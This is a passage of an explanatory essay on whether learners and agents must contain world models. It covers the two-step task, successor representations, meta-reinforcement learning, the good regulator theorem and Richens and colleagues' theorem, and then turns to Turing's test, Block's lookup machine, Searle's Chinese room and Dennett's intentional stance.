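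The value-learner half of this mixture may have another source. In *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, Morris and Cushman (2019) explain that someone might plan with a model but choose a whole sequence in advance, such as "left, then right", and carry it out without checking where the first choice led. After a win, that person would repeat the sequence and so look like a value learner. Morris and Cushman changed the rewards so that value learning and preplanned sequences predicted different choices, and found evidence of both in the same people. Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) argued that people who misunderstand the instructions can also look partly habitual because they are planning with the wrong model.

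In the original task, planning earns no extra reward. When Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan simulated it in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits*, the best value learner won on 55.8% of trials and the best map learner on 55.7%, where chance was 50%. The transitions and rewards were so unpredictable that knowing the structure hardly helped. Kool and colleagues found the same across a wide range of settings, then designed a version in which planning earned more. People relied on a model more in that version, so a low score for planning in the original may partly reflect a sensible decision not to plan.

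For animals, which cannot be told the rules, researchers wanted a version in which using a model would bring more reward. Akam and colleagues simulated one with a single option in each of X and Y. The common transitions happened 80% of the time. One situation gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swapped every 50 trials. The map learner was rewarded on 64.9% of trials and the value learner on 59.4%. However, this version also made it easier for learners without a model of the transitions to pass the test.

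### Passing the two-step task with richer habits

Even the plain value learner seemed to use a model in this version. When it has correctly learned that A is better, its value for A is well above its value for B, so it tends to choose A again whatever happens next. Good choices are also more often followed by a win after a common transition or a loss after a rare one, the two cases in which a map learner repeats its choice. The value learner therefore repeated its choice more often in those cases, though it did not use the transitions. The false signal disappeared when the statistical analysis also accounted for whether each choice was the better one.

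That correction did not help with a learner that has four habits instead of one. It treats the end of the last trial as part of its present situation, and model-free learning gives it a rule for each case:

- after a win in X, choose A
- after a win in Y, choose B
- after a loss in X, choose B
- after a loss in Y, choose A

Under these rules, someone who chose A, reached Y by the rare route and won would switch to B, just as a map learner would. The rules need not change when X and Y swap payoffs, and a learner can follow them without predicting anything. They do fit the transitions, because A is the right response to a win in X only if A usually leads there. An observer who knew how the rules had come about could therefore infer something about the task from them, as with the stored list of turns for the T-maze. But the learner has no separate record of where A leads that it could combine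 with new information. Its choices also differ from a map learner's over several trials, because only the latest trial affects them, whereas earlier wins and losses continue to influence a map learner.

Akam and colleagues then simulated a learner that does use earlier trials. It keeps a running estimate of the probability that Y, rather than X, is currently the good situation. If the estimate starts at 50%, one win in Y raises it to 80% and a second raises it to 94%, ignoring the small chance that the payoffs have swapped in between. The learner then follows a fixed rule, choosing A if X is probably good and B if Y is. It won about as often as the map learner, and its pattern of choices over many trials looked almost the same. Akam and colleagues could distinguish the two by fitting both models to simulated data, but they had 100,000 trials for each learner, while people usually do about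 200.

This learner does have a model, because its internal estimate tracks a hidden fact about its surroundings and its choices depend on that estimate. Akam and colleagues call this a form of world model, though it doesn't predict which situation a choice will lead to. The learner would meet the correlation standard but not the one that requires transition information. Real animals may well learn this way. In 2024 Marta Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Mark Walton reported that mice in a two-step task seemed to use knowledge of its hidden structure, and that a neural network that learned to track hidden states reproduced their results.

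### Storing predictions of where actions lead

A learner can also store predictions in a form that saves it from planning step by step. In 1993 Dayan proposed the *successor representation*, which records how often the learner can expect to visit each later state if it goes on behaving as it usually does. The learner stores what each state is worth separately. To value an action, it multiplies the expected visits to each state by that state's worth and adds up the results:

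value of an action = sum over later states of (expected visits × worth of the state)

It can learn the expected visits with the same kind of rule as the value learner, counting visits where the value learner counts rewards.

Suppose a rat can enter a left or a right corridor. The left corridor leads to room L and then to room P, and the right corridor leads to room R and then to room Q. P contains food worth 1, and Q contains none. After enough practice, the rat has stored predictions that going left will lead to one visit each to L and P, and that going right will lead to one visit each to R and Q. Left is therefore worth 1 and right 0.

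If the experimenter moves the food to Q and shows the rat both end rooms, the value of P falls to 0 and that of Q rises to 1. With the same stored predictions of visits, the right-hand corridor is now better, and the rat switches to it on its next run. The rat would pass a devaluation test for the same reason. It would also switch to B after a rare, rewarded visit to Y in the two-step task, provided one rare event did not much change its stored predictions.

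Now suppose the food stays in P and the experimenter swaps the doors, so that L leads to Q and R leads to P. The rat finds this out by starting a few times in L and R. A rat that plans one step at a time can combine the facts that right leads to R and that R now leads to P, so it goes right. The rat with the successor representation has updated its predictions for L and R, but its prediction for the left corridor still includes a visit to P. It goes left until it has walked through the corridors often enough to correct that prediction.

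Ida Momennejad and colleagues gave people a test of this kind in 2017. The participants adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed transitions, which suggests that they relied partly on stored predictions. They still adjusted to some changed transitions, which a successor representation without planning would not have done.

A learner like this has some model of the world, since it mainly stores predictions of later states. A mathematician could use a complete and accurate table of expected visits to calculate the probability of each single step under the learner's usual behaviour, but the learner does not make that calculation. It stores information about where its actions lead as totals over many steps, so it cannot easily replace one step when the world changes.

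### Networks that learn a model-based strategy

Jane Wang and colleagues showed that model-free training can produce choices that look model-based. They described the idea in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) and developed it as a theory of the brain in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018). They trained a recurrent network, whose activity carries information from one moment to the next, on many rounds of a two-step task. The network received its observations, its previous action and the reward that followed that action. A model-free algorithm adjusted the network's connections to earn more reward.

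After training, Wang and colleagues fixed the network's connections so that rewards could no longer change them. The network still adapted its choices from trial to trial, because its activity kept a trace of recent events. After a win that followed a rare transition, it tended to switch choices, as a map learner does. Researchers call this meta-learning, because slow changes to the connections had produced a second, faster way of learning in the network's activity.

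As with the navigation networks, model-free training doesn't settle whether this network has a model, and here the training algorithm is no longer running when the network adapts during a test. The network's choices don't settle the question either. If A usually leads to X throughout training, the connections could come to contain the fixed rule of the learner that estimates which situation is good, and the network would then need to store only that estimate. If A leads mostly to X in some rounds and mostly to Y in others, the network can do well only by working out from recent trials where A now leads. The blind navigation network similarly had to learn about each new building.

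### Changing where the choices lead

The best-known fix for the two-step task uses this difference. Akam and colleagues suggest occasionally reversing the transitions, so that A comes to lead mostly to Y and B mostly to X. Suppose this happens in their version of the task while Y is the good situation. The learner with a fixed rule wins in Y, correctly infers that Y is good and chooses B, which now usually leads to X. It wins 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. A map learner that keeps updating its record of the transitions chooses A and wins 68% of the time.

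| Learner | Switches after a rare, rewarded transition | Adjusts when an outcome loses its value elsewhere | Adjusts when a later transition changes elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain value learner | No | No | No |
| Four habits based on the last trial | Yes | No | No |
| Estimate of the good situation with a fixed rule | Yes | No | No |
| Successor representation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Map learner that plans step by step | Yes | Yes | Yes |

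The entries describe these learners before they have practised the change in question, and practice can alter them. A learner that has experienced many reversals could track which situation is good and which way the transitions currently run, and then follow four fixed rules. It would choose A if X is good and A leads mostly to X, B if only one of those facts changes, and A again if both change. This learner has to combine the two facts because neither is enough alone, much as the digging learner had to combine its starting side with its turn.

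It seems misleading to call this learner a mimic with no model, because it has to know where A currently leads to choose correctly. But it can't use that knowledge in a situation for which it has no rule. An experimenter could test this by adding a third situation, Z, showing the learner that A now leads there, and separately letting it find a large reward in Z. A map learner would choose A on the next trial, but the learner with four rules would have no rule to apply.

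Experimenters can therefore learn most from an animal's first choice after a new kind of change. But each animal makes only one such choice for each kind of change, which leaves very little data. Akam and colleagues also suggest limiting training so that animals have no time to discover the shortcuts, but this limits the data too. Researchers want thousands of trials to compare choices with brain activity, and training that long gives an animal time to turn planning into a set of rules. For that reason, Akam and colleagues suggest accepting that behaviour may not distinguish the strategies, and using neural recordings to try to tell them apart.

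## Does success at many goals require a world model?

Devaluation, reversals and the two-step task can each rule out particular learners, but someone can usually describe another learner that passes without the model in question. Other researchers have instead tried to prove that any sufficiently successful system must have a model, whatever its design. The conclusion of such a proof depends on its definitions of "success" and "model".

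### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, studied regulators, which keep results steady while the system around them varies. In the thermostat example from *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, the weather outside is the system, the heater setting is the regulator's action, and together they determine the temperature indoors. For Conant and Ashby, the best regulator is the one that minimises the entropy of the outcomes, which measures how much they vary. If the indoor temperature is always the same, the entropy is 0. If it takes two values equally often, the entropy is 1 bit.

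Suppose that on cold days the thermostat picks at random between two settings that lead to different indoor temperatures. Shifting some probability towards whichever temperature is already more common would make the outcomes less varied, so this thermostat can't be optimal. If the two settings led to the same temperature, it could use just one of them and do equally well. The simplest optimal regulator therefore takes one action for each state of the system. Conant and Ashby call it a model of the system because its actions are a function of the system's states.

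This requires very little of a model, because a function can be constant. In a room so well insulated that the indoor temperature depends only on the heater, a heater fixed on low produces the same temperature every day. The entropy of the temperature is then 0, so no regulator could do better, and the heater's action is a function of the weather in the sense the theorem needs. But that action carries no information about the weather. A heater left off all winter would also count as perfect, since entropy doesn't depend on whether the outcome is good.

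The theorem is more informative when the weather affects the room and the heater has to compensate. Someone could then estimate the outdoor temperature from the heater setting, which meets the correlation standard for a world model. The setting still doesn't predict what any action would do.

The paper's title also claims more than its proof shows. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some equally successful regulators are not models in their sense, and call these "unnecessarily complex". They still conclude that a brain must form models of its environment to regulate successfully and efficiently. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, says the paper may have the most misleading title and summary he has seen on a mathematics paper. He argues that the claim is false if making a model means working out a system's variables or structure from information about them.

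Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version of the theorem that covers every good regulator. They call a system a good regulator if, from some starting point, it and its surroundings remain in acceptable situations for ever. An observer can list which outside states occur with each internal state along the way, and treat them as what the system "believes" to be possible when it is in that internal state. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change consistently, meaning that after each action and signal, the new set includes every outside state that someone reasoning correctly from the old set would still consider possible.

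This theorem applies even to a doorstop, which has only one internal state, so its "belief" is always that the door is somewhere acceptable. Virgo and colleagues accept this result and call the doorstop's model trivial. They contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change as each clue rules out a suspect. They also stress that the observer chooses what counts as the system, what its goal is and how to interpret its states, so the model depends partly on the observer's choices. Because the theorem covers both the doorstop and the detective, success at regulation cannot show which kind of model a system has.

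### Success at a whole class of goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, reach a stronger conclusion by assuming much more success. They also reject the good regulator theorem as evidence for models, because a policy that never randomises can still take the same action in every situation. Their own theorem applies to agents (systems that act) that can pursue many different goals and do nearly as well as possible at all of them.

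They make four assumptions about the agent's surroundings:

- There are finitely many states and at least two actions.
- The transition function never changes.
- From any state, some sequence of actions can lead to any other.
- The agent always observes the current state.

The T-maze qualifies if the learner can walk back to the junction from either arm. The agent's policy gives one definite action for every history and goal. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about the agent's design, training or internal workings.

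In the paper, goals are made up of sub-goals. A sub-goal is a state to reach or an action to take, now, at the next step or eventually. "Eventually turn left at the junction, and next be in the left arm" has two sub-goals in sequence, so its *depth* is 2. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of such a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest alternative.

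The *failure rate*, δ, compares the agent with the best possible agent, so unavoidable failures do not count against it. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest chance any agent could have. If the best possible robot would get the machine repaired or reported 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must do so at least 54% of the time.

In this theorem, a world model is a set of estimates of all the transition probabilities, with a limit on how wrong each estimate can be.

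### Reading a probability from choices

Suppose the junction is now so slippery that a left turn leads to the left arm only 70% of the time. An investigator who doesn't know this figure can find it by giving the agent a series of goals and watching what the agent does first.

Each goal requires ten left turns at the junction and offers two alternatives. Either at most k of the turns end in the left arm, or more than k do. The alternatives require different first actions, so the agent's first action shows which one it is attempting.

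The agent can't influence how many turns succeed, because it has to turn left each time. It can always get back to the junction for another try, because every state is reachable. All it can do is choose the likelier alternative. If X is the number of turns that end in the left arm, then:

P(X = r) = 10! ÷ (r! × (10 − r)!) × 0.7ʳ × 0.3¹⁰⁻ʳ

| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Optimal agent's choice |
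|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than 5 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | More than 6 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most 7 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most 8 |

The optimal agent first chooses "at most" when k is 7. Dividing 7 by the ten tries gives 0.7, the true probability. (The algorithm that Richens and colleagues publish subtracts a half first and so returns 0.65, but their proof of the general error bound uses the plain ratio.)

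The investigator needs only the agent's first action for each value of k, so the agent never has to make the ten turns. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state recovers the whole transition function. The T-maze has four states and two actions, so there are 4 × 2 × 4 = 32 probabilities to recover, many of them 0.

An imperfect agent sometimes chooses the less likely alternative. With δ = 0.1, it can do so only if that alternative is at least 90% as likely as the other. No pair in the table is that close, so the agent must switch at the same point as the optimal agent. With δ = 0.5, it could choose either alternative when k is 6 or 7, so the investigator might find the switch at 6, 7 or 8 and estimate the probability as anything from 0.6 to 0.8.

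### How accurate the recovered model is

For a true probability p, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate satisfies:

|estimate − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the depth of the goals and not the number of tries. Each try takes two sub-goals, one for turning left at the junction and one for the result, and the first action adds one more. Ten tries therefore make a goal of depth 21. For p = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the bound is:

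| Tries | Goal depth | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.153 |
| 25 | 51 | 0.097 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.048 |

Quadrupling the number of tries halves the largest possible error. Even an agent that performs poorly must have an accurate model if it maintains that performance on deep enough goals. For example, an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate would have to maintain that rate on goals up to depth 451 to guarantee an error of at most 0.097.

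The bound is less reassuring for rare events. Suppose a left turn has a 0.005 chance of leading to the right arm. The chance that this never happens in 100 tries is 61%, so an optimal agent would choose "at most 0" over "more than 0", just as it would if the event were impossible. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent with a limited goal depth need not know about some unlikely transitions. An agent could therefore succeed at every goal up to depth 201 and have no information about an accident that happens once in 200 turns.

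### Agents that pursue only the next result

The bound gives no information at depth 1, because n − 1 is then 0. Richens and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem about *myopic* agents, whose goals must all be achieved immediately after their first action. Even if such an agent is optimal, it may be impossible to infer any limit on any transition probability from its behaviour.

An agent that has to be in the left arm at the next step only needs to know which action is most likely to get it there. It would turn left if left worked 70% of the time and right 20%, and also if the figures were 51% and 50%. A left turn therefore shows that left is at least as likely to work as right. Either choice is optimal when both are equally likely to work, so each probability could still be anything from 0 to 1.

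The theorem shows only that myopic agents don't need a world model to succeed, not that they lack one. The value learner from the T-maze is a simple example of an agent that doesn't need one.

### An experiment with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of their procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions, where each action had at most five possible results in each state. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of training. The procedure had access only to the agents' choices.

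| Steps of training | Average error, depth 10 | Average error, depth 50 | Average error, depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

All of the agents failed some goals completely, which violated the theorem's main assumption. The procedure still recovered fairly accurate probabilities as long as the agents did well on average. This is useful because few real systems would do well at every goal in a large class.

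However, these agents were model-based. Each had estimated the transition probabilities from its training and planned with them. The experiment therefore shows that researchers can recover a model from the choices of an agent that has one, but not that reward training without a built-in model would produce one.

The reported errors are probably averages over only the transitions that can happen, although Richens and colleagues describe them as averages over all transitions. With 20 possible next states, the true probabilities average 0.05, so guessing 0 for every transition would give an average error of 0.05. If the averages do leave out impossible transitions, most of the remaining error seems to come from the agents' own mistaken estimates. After 10,000 steps, an agent has tried each action in each state about 100 times on average, and an estimate of a 0.2 probability from 100 tries is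 typically wrong by about 0.03. After 500 steps, it has tried each about five times, and the typical error is about 0.13. Deeper goals barely reduced the error for the least experienced agents, perhaps because the procedure was already recovering those mistaken estimates.

Richens and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for this situation. If an agent acts almost optimally by the standards of its own model, the procedure recovers that model, even if the model is wrong. This version assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't show that one exists.

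They make a similar point about older *representation theorems*, such as Leonard Savage's, which show that someone whose choices meet certain conditions of rationality acts as if maximising expected value under some set of beliefs. An observer may be able to assign beliefs and preferences even to an agent that acts at random, so being able to assign them doesn't show that the agent has learned anything about its surroundings. In the main theorem, by contrast, the recovered probabilities have to match the real ones.

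### Random choices and hidden states

Real agents often randomise their actions and often cannot observe everything that matters. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

For agents that randomise, the failure rate has to be below 0.5. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between "at most k" and "more than k" succeeds half the time, because exactly one of the two must happen. Since no success rate can exceed 1, it achieves at least half of the best possible rate while knowing nothing about the maze. An agent with a failure rate below 0.5 has to favour the likelier alternative whenever the difference is large enough, and the investigator looks for the k at which its preference changes.

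The guarantee is weaker than it is for agents that never randomise. For p = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, Cifuentes's bound is 0.178 at depth 51 and 0.074 at depth 201, compared with 0.097 and 0.048 for those agents. In practice the investigator would also have to give the agent each goal many times to estimate how often it chooses each alternative.

The same bound holds when the agent cannot fully observe its state. Cifuentes calls this counterintuitive because it includes worlds where every state looks the same. A blindfolded learner in the T-maze shows why it is possible. If it turns at random, it will eventually have turned left at the junction ten times, and each of those turns has a 70% chance of ending in the left arm. Since the goal has no time limit, wandering works as well as any other method, and only the first choice matters. The learner can achieve the goal without being able to tell that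 it has.

Cifuentes notes two limits on this extension. First, the goals are about the real states of the world, whereas a learner might more naturally have goals about what it observes. If every state looks the same to the learner, it can be optimal at all goals about its observations without any information about the transitions. Second, the result might also fail if goals had to be achieved quickly.

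The same reasoning applies to the original theorem. In a world that meets the theorem's assumptions, an agent that moves at random will eventually reach every state with probability 1. It is therefore optimal at any goal of the form "eventually reach this state, then eventually reach that one", however many states the goal lists. So the need for knowledge comes from goals that require a result at the next step, where the agent can't try again after a failure, rather than from depth alone.

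The goals in the recovery procedure have this feature, but they are also close to direct questions about the transition function. An agent that chooses correctly between "at most 6 out of 10" and "more than 6 out of 10" has, in effect, answered a question about the probability, so it is less surprising that the probability can be recovered from its choices. The theorem is still informative, because the agent gives these answers through its actions and doesn't have to be trained to report probabilities. But an agent that is good at everyday tasks, such as getting to places and fetching things, might not be able to make these choices correctly.

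Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. A formal goal that includes "at most 6 out of 10" has to list every acceptable sequence of results, and for ten tries the two alternatives together list all 1,024 sequences. Cifuentes instead uses goals with only two sequences, such as "ten successes in a row, or three failures in a row". Richens and colleagues used goals of a similar form in their experiment.

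With p = 0.7, the chance of ten successes in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028. The chance of two failures in a row is 0.09, and the chance of three is 0.027. An optimal agent therefore chooses two failures over ten successes, but ten successes over three failures. The first choice implies that p is at most about 0.755, and the second that it is at least about 0.698. Cifuentes proves that, for agents that never randomise, the error from such goals eventually shrinks faster than the original bound as the number of tries grows.

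### Changed surroundings and causal models

The transition function in these theorems never changes. In an earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt considered agents whose surroundings do change. They proved that an agent that adapts to a large enough range of changes must have learned a causal model of its surroundings. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* explains that the proof represents the world as a network of causes and effects, where one point is the agent's decision and another is how good the result is. The summary places this work in a wider effort to prove that agents selected for a certain kind of success must have certain properties, such as a world model.

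Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to new surroundings requires strictly more knowledge than succeeding at new goals in the same surroundings. For example, in the maze with the lamp, the state after each run is "food on the left, lamp lit" half the time and "food on the right, lamp unlit" the other half. These probabilities are the same whether the experimenter places the food first and sets the lamp to match, or sets the lamp first and places the food to match. An agent could therefore know them exactly, and achieve every goal in the maze as well as possible, without any information about which comes first.

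If a visitor started switching the lamp on, the agent would need to know whether the food determines the lamp or the lamp determines the food. It should ignore the lamp in the first case and keep following it in the second. So an agent that can pursue any goal in a familiar maze may still fail when someone changes how the maze works. Richens and colleagues leave open exactly how much causal knowledge their agents must have.

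### What an investigator can conclude from behaviour

An agent's total behaviour is its policy across every history and goal. The main theorem therefore shows that the total behaviour of a sufficiently competent agent determines the transition function, to within some error. This meets the transition standard for a world model.

Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy encodes a world model. They say explicitly that they do not prove the agent plans with it, and that they make no deeper claims about what the agent knows. A lookup table with the right action for every history and goal would also satisfy the theorem, so the theorem does not show that the agent uses a model. *General agents need world models* is the paper's title in the conference proceedings, but "contain" describes the result better than "need", which could suggest that the agents depend on their models when they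 act.

Richens and colleagues also conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents, and they present this as a reply to Brooks's view that intelligent behaviour is possible without explicit models. This is right if it means no agent can meet their conditions without acquiring information about the transitions. It doesn't imply that designers have to build in a model, and it doesn't count against Brooks's robots, which did not have to succeed at a large class of goals. A policy could also encode the transitions without the central, explicit model that Brooks objected to.

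The assumption of competence is the hardest part to establish. Suppose the best possible agent would always achieve a goal, and the agent under test achieves it in all 30 trials. An agent with a true success rate of 90% would do this about 4% of the time, so the trials can't completely rule out a failure rate of 0.1. When even the best agent would succeed only 65% of the time, as with "more than 6 out of 10", distinguishing it from an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 would take several hundred trials. Cifuentes calculates that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so nobody could test them all.

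The proof doesn't require success at all of the goals. For each transition, it uses about as many goals as there are tries, or ten in the maze example. An investigator who already knows the maze can also run the procedure without first showing that the agent is competent, then compare the recovered probabilities with the real ones. If they match for all 32 transitions, the agent's choices contain that information, whatever it would do with other goals. This finite behavioural test works for a program that accepts such goals as input, but a rat would first have to learn what "more than 6 out of 10" requires, and that training could itself teach it the answers.

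A failed test would be harder to interpret, because an agent may have a good model but plan badly with it. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure could then underestimate what the agent has learned. Examining the agent's internals might still reveal the model.

Ordinary success can fall far short of the theorem's conditions, as it did for the network that Wijmans and colleagues trained in a single building. The network reached every target, but "eventually reach this target" is a goal of depth 1, for which the theorem gives no bound. An agent wandering at random with no time limit would also reach every target. The network was impressive because its routes were short, but the theorem's definition of success ignores route length. The short routes are good evidence that the network had information about the building's layout, since it had to start in the right direction for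 each target. But the theorem doesn't establish whether the results of moves it never needed to make, such as walking into a wall, could also be worked out from its policy.

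## Could a system behave correctly and understand nothing?

An agent that does well enough at enough goals must contain information about what its actions do, but a lookup table with the right entries would contain the same information. Most people would hesitate to say that such a table understands anything. Philosophers first debated whether they are right by considering machines that hold conversations.

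### Turing's test

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a question about a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead him. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questions.

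Turing thought the question of whether machines can think was too meaningless to discuss, but he still considered whether the imitation game was a fair substitute for it. He accepted that a machine might think very differently from a person and play badly as a result, so failure would show little, though he was much more willing to rely on success.

Turing's main reason for judging understanding by behaviour was that teachers already use a similar test. An oral examination can show whether a student understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". In his example, a student has written a sonnet that compares someone to a summer's day, and the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well. The student answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the student replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. A student who had only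 memorised the poem would soon get stuck. Experimenters use a similar test when they change how much a rat values its food and see whether it adjusts its behaviour.

### Block's machine

The student who memorised the poem gets stuck when the examiner asks something unexpected. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine with a prepared reply to everything.

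Block first improved the view he wanted to attack by removing the human judge, because people are too easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA had shown this in the 1960s. It might respond to a sentence containing "father" by asking what else came to mind when the user thought of their father, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block instead defined conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He wrote "capacity" because an intelligent person might be paralysed or choose to give stupid answers. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

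The machine works as follows:

1. Limit the conversation to an hour. People can type only so many words in that time, so the number of possible conversations is finite, though enormous.
2. A team of programmers lists every conversation in which one party's remarks are all sensible. To keep the personality consistent, they might write what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say.
3. The judge types a remark, A. The machine finds the conversations on the list that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
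4. The judge types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It continues in this way until the hour is over.

A smaller version stores one reply for each point the conversation could reach. If the judge had only three possible remarks and spoke twice, the machine would need 3 replies for the possible opening remarks and 3 × 3 = 9 for the possible pairs of remarks, or 12 in total. Block supposes that English has 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe.

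His argument has two premises:

- The machine can reply sensibly to anything that anyone says to it within the hour.
- The machine is not intelligent, because it only matches the conversation so far against a list.

So the ability to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence. Block also concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, a view he calls psychologism.

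The argument also applies to animals and robots. Block imagines Martians whose eyes send their brains pictures made of black and white dots. The number of possible pictures is finite, so the number of sequences in a given time is too, and a robot could in principle store an action for each sequence. The numbers grow very quickly, and even a single picture of 10 by 10 dots can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

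### Is the machine really unintelligent?

The machine is designed to be capable of sensible replies, so most of the dispute is about the second premise. One objection is that if this machine has only its programmers' intelligence, the same must be true of every machine that people build. Block replies that a machine that learned or solved problems would have its own intelligence, whereas programmers wrote every joke this one makes. He compares it to someone who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The games are brilliant, but nobody who knew the trick would credit the copyist. This example also answers the complaint that Block has redefined "intelligent", because the ordinary concept already allows a performance to be misleading.

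Block's argument depends on how simple the machine's processing is, not on where its replies came from. He says in a footnote that if the machine had come into existence by a cosmic accident, it would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as elementary. The argument therefore also applies to a table filled by reward, even though no programmer wrote the entries.

Block admits he can't say much about what richer kind of processing intelligence requires. He thinks he doesn't need to, just as someone can reject a definition of life that makes paper clips alive without having a better definition. This is a good reply if the machine's lack of intelligence is as obvious as the paper clip's lack of life. Someone who believes understanding is purely an ability may not find it so obvious, and the argument gives them little reason to agree beyond a description of the machine.

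Block claims only that at least one kind of internal process is not enough for intelligence, so he would accept that Martians with very different processes from ours could be intelligent. If psychologists discovered that people work like his machine, he might have to call the machine intelligent too, but he sees overwhelming evidence that people don't work that way.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that Block's machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If so, the machine isn't an example of intelligent behaviour without intelligence. But this reply works only if the machine would say something different from what an intelligent being would say. One possible difference is that the machine can't discuss anything that happened after its programmers finished. Block answers that an intelligent castaway couldn't discuss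 recent events either.

Block's critic might point to the time limit as another difference between the list and a person, because the list must eventually run out. Block replies that people eventually die. The critic can answer that a person could in principle go on for ever, if we ignore death, boredom and limited memory. But this requires distinguishing a person's language ability from their memory and motives, which are internal parts that a purely behavioural definition was not supposed to rely on.

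### The Chinese room

John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) made a more ambitious argument that applied to every computer program, not only to lists. His example was some programs by Roger Schank that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, most people say no, although the story doesn't tell them. Schank's programs could answer such questions, and some researchers claimed that they literally understood the stories.

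Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with a large amount of Chinese writing. People outside pass in more Chinese symbols, and a rulebook in English tells him which symbols to pass back. He identifies the symbols only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the symbols coming in are stories and questions, or that the ones he passes out are answers. With good enough rules, his answers would be as good as a native speaker's, yet he would understand none of them. He argues that a computer running the same rules as its program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand the stories either.

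According to the *systems reply*, Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still understand no Chinese, so nothing in the system could understand it.

That last step needs more support, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. For example, a man is not a pump, although his heart is. Searle also argues that the part of him that understands English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese has only rules about which shape follows which. He accuses his opponents of assuming what is in dispute, that the system must understand because it gives the right answers. But his own confidence that it doesn't understand comes largely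 from asking what the man understands, and defenders of the systems reply already accept that he understands no Chinese.

The *robot reply* is that a computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs would have the missing connection to hamburgers, because its symbols would have causes and effects in the world. Searle says that anyone who makes this reply concedes that handling symbols is not enough by itself. He then imagines himself inside the robot, where some symbols come from the camera and others move the arms. He still wouldn't know what any of them mean, so he concludes that the robot has no mental states.

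Animals are more like the robot than the room, since their internal states also have causes and effects in the world. Suppose the man in the robot had no rulebook but received a sweet whenever the robot did something useful. With enough practice, he might learn which symbols to pass out and which would come in next. His notes could then contain a good model of how the robot's actions change what its camera picks up, though he might never guess that there was a robot. This variation on Searle's story suggests that someone can predict the results of actions without knowing what the predictions are about. It is less clear that the robot as a whole would lack that knowledge, because its symbols would depend on real objects and guide how it acts on them.

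The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* identifies the argument's main target as functionalism, the view that a state's causal role, not its material, makes it a mental state. Searle thinks that understanding depends on causal powers like those of the brain, and that no program provides them by itself. Block is less restrictive and thinks that some symbol-manipulating systems could be intelligent, as long as their internal states affect one another in the right ways.

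### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as having them predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail, and that nothing more is needed. In *Intentional Systems* (1971) and *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he described three ways to predict what something will do. We can use the laws of physics (the physical stance), assume that it will work as designed (the design stance), or work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predict that it will act sensibly on those beliefs and desires (the intentional stance).

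The method doesn't work on everything. Anyone who thought that the value learner in the T-maze wanted the food and believed the food was on the left would wrongly expect the learner to go right once the food had made it sick. The same description correctly predicts what both the map learner and the stored list of its turns will do. Taken literally, Dennett's account therefore gives the list the same beliefs and desires as the map learner.

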